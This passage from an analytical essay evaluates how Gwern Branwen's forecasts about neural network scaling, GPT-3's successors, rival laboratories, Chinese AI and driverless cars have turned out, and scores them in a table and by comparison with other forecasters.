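The larger size matters because Gwern also expected, "eyeballing the graphs", that many benchmarks like WinoGrande would fall by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. WinoGrande tests common sense by asking a model which of two things fits a gap in a sentence. Gwern didn't define "fall", but it probably means reaching human performance.

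*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives a more systematic projection, based on the benchmark scores of eight models of different sizes in the GPT-3 paper. It warns that such projections can't be derived directly from the scaling laws, because those describe performance on the training task, not on the benchmarks. Gwern was presumably looking at the benchmark graphs, so the warning doesn't refute the forecast, but it does mean that the forecast was less well supported than the loss calculation.

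### Would anyone follow OpenAI?

Gwern expected further scaling, perhaps by 100 to 1,000 times, but doubted that OpenAI's rivals would attempt it soon. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". Money wasn't the obstacle, since *June 2020 News* (2020) listed 2018 budgets of about $51 million for OpenAI and $700 million for DeepMind.

Gwern's explanation differed by company. Google Brain, Google's own research group, was too practical to spend heavily on something so speculative. DeepMind held what Gwern called the weak scaling hypothesis, that general intelligence needs large amounts of compute but researchers must first invent the right algorithms, more or less one part of the brain at a time. Gwern guessed this would take DeepMind another decade or two. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it could never have won by DeepMind's method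 and had little to lose by betting on scale. Gwern dismissed most other labs, including Facebook's, as "irrelevant and uninterested".

Gwern called China "a question mark", seeing some interest there in general intelligence and little of the hostility common in the West. But Gwern also thought that money for surveillance and online shopping was so plentiful that other research suffered, and that Chinese AI overall "may be overestimated". That last remark is hard to score because it is so hedged and there is no measure of how highly people estimated Chinese AI.

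Gwern had posted much of this analysis in an online discussion in July 2020. There, Gwern also suggested watching whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects", which included Microsoft, Nvidia, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, would start training very large models or go on dismissing them.

Gwern's claim about rivals soon came up in an argument over whether OpenAI was bringing dangerous AI closer. One participant cited Gwern's analysis as a reason to think that, without OpenAI, nobody would have built much larger models for years. Another replied that companies would get there anyway, one paper at a time, because bigger models were better products, and that OpenAI was a few years ahead at most. Gwern joined in around 22 August and didn't dispute that others would get there eventually, but argued that a few years could decide who arrived first, and that they were a large part of the time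 remaining if general intelligence might come by about 2028, as DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had long projected. On this reading, Gwern was predicting only that rivals would be delayed.

### The monthly issues after GPT-3

The next issue, *June 2020 News*, mostly reinforced the case for scaling. Gwern linked to image GPT, which OpenAI had built by training the GPT-2 design to predict the next pixel of small images. It matched more elaborate methods of learning from unlabelled pictures. Gwern also thought that, given the progress in language models, programs able to play the negotiation game Diplomacy in ordinary language "surely can't be too much more difficult". Genetics had long been the newsletter's other main interest, but Gwern now judged that embryo selection would change society little over the next decade or two compared with AI.

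In the same issue, Gwern discounted the parameter count of GShard, a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. GShard is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only a small part of the network. Gwern compared it to thousands of small, repetitive models pasted together and treated it as equivalent to an ordinary model of perhaps 60 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model of this kind would not fulfil the forecast as Gwern meant it. When Google passed a trillion with a similar model, Switch Transformer, Gwern commented in January 2021 that the approach was starting to show its limits.

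Gwern's one-line summaries mention AI or hardware "overhang" in July and August 2020, and AI scaling in September, October and November. An overhang is computing power that exists but that nobody is using for AI yet. Gwern thought there was a great deal of it, and that the limiting factor was people's willingness to use it.

In the January 2021 issue, Branwen called two new OpenAI systems "further blessings of scale". DALL·E draws pictures from written descriptions, and CLIP matches pictures with text. CLIP had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and could classify many kinds of picture without training for each one. But it learned by matching pairs rather than predicting what comes next, and Branwen wondered why prediction worked so well in one case and matching in another. This question qualifies the argument about GPT-3, which had centred on predicting text.

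The success of these systems also revived Gwern's old suspicion that GANs might have been "ultimately a dead end". By May 2021, OpenAI's diffusion models, which produce a picture by repeatedly removing noise, had beaten the best large GAN. Gwern wrote that this was expected because diffusion models scaled well.

In February 2021 Gwern called Alibaba's reproduction of DALL·E "shockingly fast". A month later, though, Gwern asked for the last three major new ideas from purely Chinese laboratories that could compare with GPT-3, DALL·E and CLIP, clearly expecting no good answer. Both comments could be right if Chinese laboratories reproduced work quickly but were slower to produce new ideas. The original remark about overestimation did not include that distinction.

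The April issue, which went out in June, reported models of GPT-3's size. The Korean internet company Naver had announced one with 204 billion parameters, and Huawei had built a Chinese one with 200 billion. Huawei's had trained on relatively little text, and Gwern considered it only a partial replication. "Who knew Naver was even trying?" Gwern asked. As recently as October 2020, Gwern had noted that no new model exceeded even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. Neither company was on the list of usual suspects, so their models were the sign Gwern had said to watch for, though the issue doesn't mention that earlier comment.

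Google had also announced models of around 100 billion parameters for conversation and search. These fit the original account of Google better, since Gwern had expected the company to build large models when it saw a way to use them in products.

The hardware links from 2021 strongly support the claim that trillion-parameter models were within reach. Nvidia had software that could train one on 3,072 GPUs at 502 petaflop/s. By the same rough proportion as before, about six weeks at that speed would be enough to train the model on as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Microsoft could fit a trillion parameters on 16 GPUs, which greatly eased the memory limit Gwern had complained about in 2016. Training a model that size on so few chips would still take far too long. At full speed, one of Google's newest clusters could exceed 1,000 petaflop/s, enough to supply GPT-3's training compute in under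 four days.

In May 2021 Gwern was also interested in MLP-Mixer, an image classifier from Google that did not use the transformer's attention mechanism. It started behind more specialised designs but caught up as the data grew. Gwern thought critics who pointed to its slightly worse scores were missing the reason for studying it. Other problems seemed to depend less on size. Gwern had blamed some of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic and anagrams on the way it breaks text into tokens, and now hoped that models reading raw characters would finally manage rhymes and puns. In the five issues from 2021, Gwern did not return to the WinoGrande forecast or say what a trillion-parameter language model would be able to do that GPT-3 could not.

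## How the dated claims turned out

Gwern rarely wrote forecasts that could be scored as written. Scoring one means restating it so that it could fail, naming a test, and then marking it right, partly right, wrong, still open or too vague. The wording of the restatement matters, because a generous paraphrase can make almost any claim look right. In 2018, for example, Gwern wrote that the future of self-driving cars was "in considerably more doubt" than that of factory robots. No outcome could prove that wrong as it stands. It becomes testable if it means that driverless cars would not come into general use for years, but another reader might reasonably restate it differently.

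Researchers often judge forecasters by calibration, meaning that about 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. One common measure is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Gwern almost never stated a probability. A scorer could read "doubtless" as 95% or as 80%, but the penalty for a miss is then 0.90 or 0.64, so the result depends mostly on how the scorer interprets such words. Deadlines are nearly as rare. A claim without one can come true but never definitively fail, which biases the score in Gwern's favour.

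The choice of claims is another source of bias. Anybody choosing in 2026 knows that scaling mattered and will tend to pick remarks about it. A reader of the 2016 edition might well have picked networks that design other networks, which excited Gwern that year. In a May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern called that work "a waste of compute" compared with enlarging a standard model, and added "Oops". The list also leaves out a remark that counts in Gwern's favor. In June 2020 Gwern wrote that the game Diplomacy couldn't be much harder than what language models already did, and Meta's program Cicero was playing it well by late 2022.

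The claims also overlap. At least four of the ten depend on large networks continuing to improve, so they are closer to one correct prediction than to four. For all these reasons, the totals in the table are not a success rate.

| Year | Claim, restated so that it could fail | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Large networks that handle many tasks will become common as memory limits lift | Whether leading models are single networks with many uses | Right |
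| 2017 | GANs will be important for learning from unlabelled data | The methods that leading systems use for this | Wrong |
| 2017 | Expert iteration will be useful well beyond two-player games | Major results outside games, and how standard the method is | Partly right |
| 2018 | Deep learning will master tasks that take people more than a second of thought | Length of the tasks that models complete reliably | Right |
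| 2018 | Driverless cars will not come into general use for years | Driverless services open to the public | Partly right |
| 2019 | Simple networks will reach general intelligence through scale and varied training | A system widely accepted as generally intelligent, and how its makers built it | Still open |
| 2020 | Models with trillions of parameters will be practical and useful, and WinoGrande will fall by 10 trillion | Sizes of models in use, and their scores against people's | Partly right |
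| 2020 | Loss will keep falling and abilities keep growing for another 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | Loss and abilities of later models | Right |
| 2020 | Few rivals will adopt scaling, and GPT-3 will not lead to an arms race | Large models from other laboratories within about two years | Wrong |
| 2020 | People overestimate Chinese AI | None, without a measure of what people believed | Too vague |

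### Which techniques lasted

The forecast about large multi-task networks is a fairly clear success. The leading models now handle text, images and code, and companies adapt one model to many jobs instead of training a network for each. These models grew out of text prediction, a narrower route than the one that most interested Gwern in 2022. DeepMind had just built Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm, and Gwern hoped for a much larger successor. According to a later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Google abandoned that research after ChatGPT appeared and put DeepMind to work on a competing language model.

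Text prediction also explains much of what went wrong with the forecast about GANs. In 2017 Gwern was struck that GANs could learn to translate between two languages without any paired sentences, and inferred that they must be learning a lot about their subject matter. The inference was reasonable, but other methods took over, with next-text prediction used for language and mostly diffusion for pictures. Gwern later wrote that nobody had expected diffusion models in June 2020, and that nobody had even tried to explain afterwards why they should have. The 2017 edition did include a sound caution that GANs were some way from being critical to any product, but the forecast about unlabelled data was still wrong.

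The claim about expert iteration is harder to judge because Gwern wrote only that it "may prove useful". It did prove useful for DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by searching for formal proofs and training on those it found, and reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2022 follow-up, Gwern suggests a loosely related method, in which a model answers its own hard questions many times and is then trained on the most common answers. The majority vote serves the same purpose as search in AlphaGo Zero, since it is usually better than a single attempt.

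But the method did not become the standard way to train a reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried an AlphaGo-style search while building R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with little success. It instead used a simpler form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct final answers. The difficulty was the same as in 2017, because open-ended text has no equivalent of the rules of Go.

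### Longer tasks and driverless cars

METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it reached three hours in April. That is about ten thousand times the one second in Gwern's rule of thumb from 2018.

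The forecast that the range would expand was right, but it was easy to get right, because it would have failed only if networks had more or less stopped improving. The range also didn't expand quite as Gwern described. A model finishes a three-hour task by writing out its reasoning, trying things and checking the results, rather than in one intuitive step. In 2018 Gwern had assigned this slow, deliberate work mainly to symbolic methods, but networks now do much of it. METR's figure combines intuitive and deliberate work, so it is weak evidence of how much a network can do without writing anything down.

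The pessimism about self-driving cars held up for a while. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, less than two years after the launch that had disappointed Gwern, but expanded slowly at first. It now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Driverless cars are still a small part of all traffic, so the claim seems partly right, though it was wrong if Gwern doubted that they would ever work.

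Gwern was still pessimistic about self-driving cars in 2022, and by then gave reasons: a car's computers couldn't run the largest models quickly enough, driving required extreme reliability, and the existing companies were cautious and had too much invested in their current hardware and software. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted no major progress over the following two years, even if other robots worked well. Waymo began charging for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, which at least counts against that prediction.

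### Parameters and data

Models with more than a trillion parameters exist, and by late 2025 the largest companies could run models with several trillion. Most are mixtures of experts, however, which Gwern had discounted in 2020. Gwern had in mind ordinary, or dense, models, which use every parameter for every input. In May 2022 Gwern predicted that dense models had stopped growing and that the largest would be Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

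The reason was a 2022 DeepMind paper, usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. The OpenAI scaling laws that Gwern relied on had implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. To demonstrate this, it trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla performed better with the same amount of training compute.

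In practice the rule comes to about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If D is 20N, then C is about 120N². GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ operations would have been best spent on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. OpenAI had used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

Gwern had suggested a budget of $10 million to $100 million before any gains in efficiency, which was enough only for a large model trained on far too little text. To be trained on enough text, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 380 times GPT-3's compute. At GPT-3's price per operation, that model would cost about $1.9 billion, and one with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $190 billion.

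The forecast about WinoGrande is difficult to settle. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, while people score about 94%, and the leading laboratories have since moved on to much harder tests. The best current models probably do at least as well as people on WinoGrande, but the forecast also specified the model's size, which most of those laboratories no longer publish.

### How much of the progress came from scale?

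Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws at OpenAI in 2020 and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, has published Anthropic's record of loss during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he published it in response to a similar curve from OpenAI, which goes back to GPT-3.5. Loss falls over time in both curves, which supports Gwern's forecast that it would keep falling. But the curves plot loss against date, not compute, so they include the effect of better methods and don't test the formula Gwern used.

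Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That upper bound is about 320 times GPT-3's compute, well within the range of 100 to 1,000 times that Gwern expected in 2020. Gwern's half-serious extrapolation to human performance required 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. No model has used close to that much, yet Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Extrapolating the loss curve was a good way to predict that models would improve, but it predicted poorly when they would match people at difficult work.

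This is partly because pretraining is no longer the whole of training. In a second stage, models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure this stage at all. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning and spend more compute at run time, working through a problem before they answer. The timing doesn't prove that these models caused the speedup, but there is other evidence of a shift from pretraining toward reinforcement learning. Some very large pretrained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, disappointed people in 2025, probably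 because the same compute produced much larger gains in reinforcement learning.

Todd predicted in early 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at run time and better software for running models as agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. Todd judges that all four, including pretraining, have kept producing gains so far.

Better algorithms do little to weaken the scaling hypothesis if they only let a laboratory reach the same loss with less compute, since Gwern had always expected efficiency to improve. They would be a real problem for it if they supplied abilities that a larger version of GPT-3 could never have reached. The question remains unsettled because nobody has trained an enormous model without these improvements.

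One might reply that algorithms themselves come from compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the compute for experiments while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37%. That is a good argument that compute matters, but a weaker one for Gwern's thesis, which was about what happens inside one network as it grows, not about how many experiments its designers can run.

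The 2019 thesis also remains open for other reasons. There is no agreed test for general intelligence, and Todd finds no large effects on employment or economic output yet. But general-purpose networks have gone much further in reasoning than most critics thought possible, without special modules for symbolic logic. Some of Gwern's details already look wrong. Gwern described one network learning end to end "purely from the ultimate reward signals", whereas current models learn first from text and only later from rewards. Still, the 2019 thesis gave rewards a large part, which makes it closer to current practice than the argument about text prediction that Gwern made after GPT-3.

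### Rivals and China

Gwern's forecast about OpenAI's rivals went wrong very quickly. DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, soon after Gwern remarked on the lack of large new models. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so Gwern couldn't have known, but the forecast covered what DeepMind believed and would do as well as what it would publish.

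By May 2022, Gwern was reporting in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had their own versions of GPT-3, that Facebook was releasing one publicly, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were "prioritizing scaling". In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern had thought it unlikely that many organisations would even change their approach to research. This was wrong within two years, although the arms race came later, after ChatGPT. The milder prediction, that rivals would need time to catch up, was more accurate, since outsiders saw little from DeepMind or Google for a year or more.

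The remark about China can't be scored without knowing whose estimate Gwern thought too high. It has been right so far if it meant that Chinese laboratories would not take the lead, but it was wrong if it meant that they would not come close. The best models with downloadable weights are now Chinese, and even the pessimistic *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at no more than nine months.

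The gap in hardware is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one and will remain far behind until at least 2028. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

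This should not count in Gwern's favour, because the reasons don't match. Gwern had blamed easy money for surveillance and online shopping. Cottier and Bye blame American export controls, and the main controls on AI chips were introduced in October 2022, two years after Gwern's original remark. Gwern repeated the judgement in 2022 ("overrated probably"), this time citing unimpressive samples from Chinese models and Xi Jinping's damage to the country's technology companies. Gwern also worried that Chinese research was becoming more secretive, which would make any estimate less reliable.

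### The 2022 follow-up

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* is easier to score than the newsletters because most of its forecasts cover a fixed period, the two years to mid-2024. Gwern has since added verdicts in square brackets, some dated 2025. The page also links to a third-party evaluation from October 2024.

Gwern labels one forecast the "most important wrong prediction". Gwern expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. They would use the models out of sight, for example to rank search results, and startups would build the striking applications. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its popularity panicked the large companies into releasing their own.

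In the annotation, Gwern doesn't "feel bad" about this, because nobody, even inside OpenAI, foresaw how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient website would be. That is fair about ChatGPT itself. But a forecast that every large company would hold back for two years also assumes that nothing would change their minds. The same post predicts at least one major surprise in the period, and in 2020 Gwern had already asked whether GPT-3 might be the "Sputnik moment" that made rivals invest.

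The other verdicts are mixed. Gwern expected that someone would eventually generate music, and the companies Suno and Udio did. Neural networks largely took over the analysis of tables of data, as Gwern predicted, though he admits that specialists in the older methods disagree. Gwern also expected large image models to become resistant to deliberately misleading pictures, but this is "not yet proven" because researchers moved to smaller models and dropped the question.

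### How other forecasters did

Todd scored forecasts against about 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd also clearly missed on two forecasts, expecting much slower progress than occurred. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

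These results are not a basis for ranking Gwern against anyone, because they cover a later period and the forecasters had to give numbers and dates for questions that somebody else had chosen. But many well-informed people were still underestimating progress five years after GPT-3, which suggests that Gwern's general expectation of continued progress was less obvious than it now seems.

Numerical forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this figure to about 75%.

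Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, is a closer comparison for Gwern's claims from 2020. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and counts 19 of 35 as totally correct. The proportion falls from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Gwern's undated claims can't show a similar decline because they don't have to be right by any particular year.

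Even casual forecasts can be more exact than most of Gwern's. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* reviews a guess that the model would appear in 2020 and train on 400 gigabytes of text along with pictures. The year was right and the amount of text was close (570 gigabytes after filtering), but GPT-3 was not trained on pictures. The month before those predictions, Gwern had asked what a larger GPT-2 would look like but didn't offer an answer that anyone could check.

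Gwern's looser style did well on mathematics. In May 2022, when listing possible surprises for the next two years, Gwern wrote "Perhaps math?" and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to an abrupt improvement. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, and now calls that estimate "woefully off".
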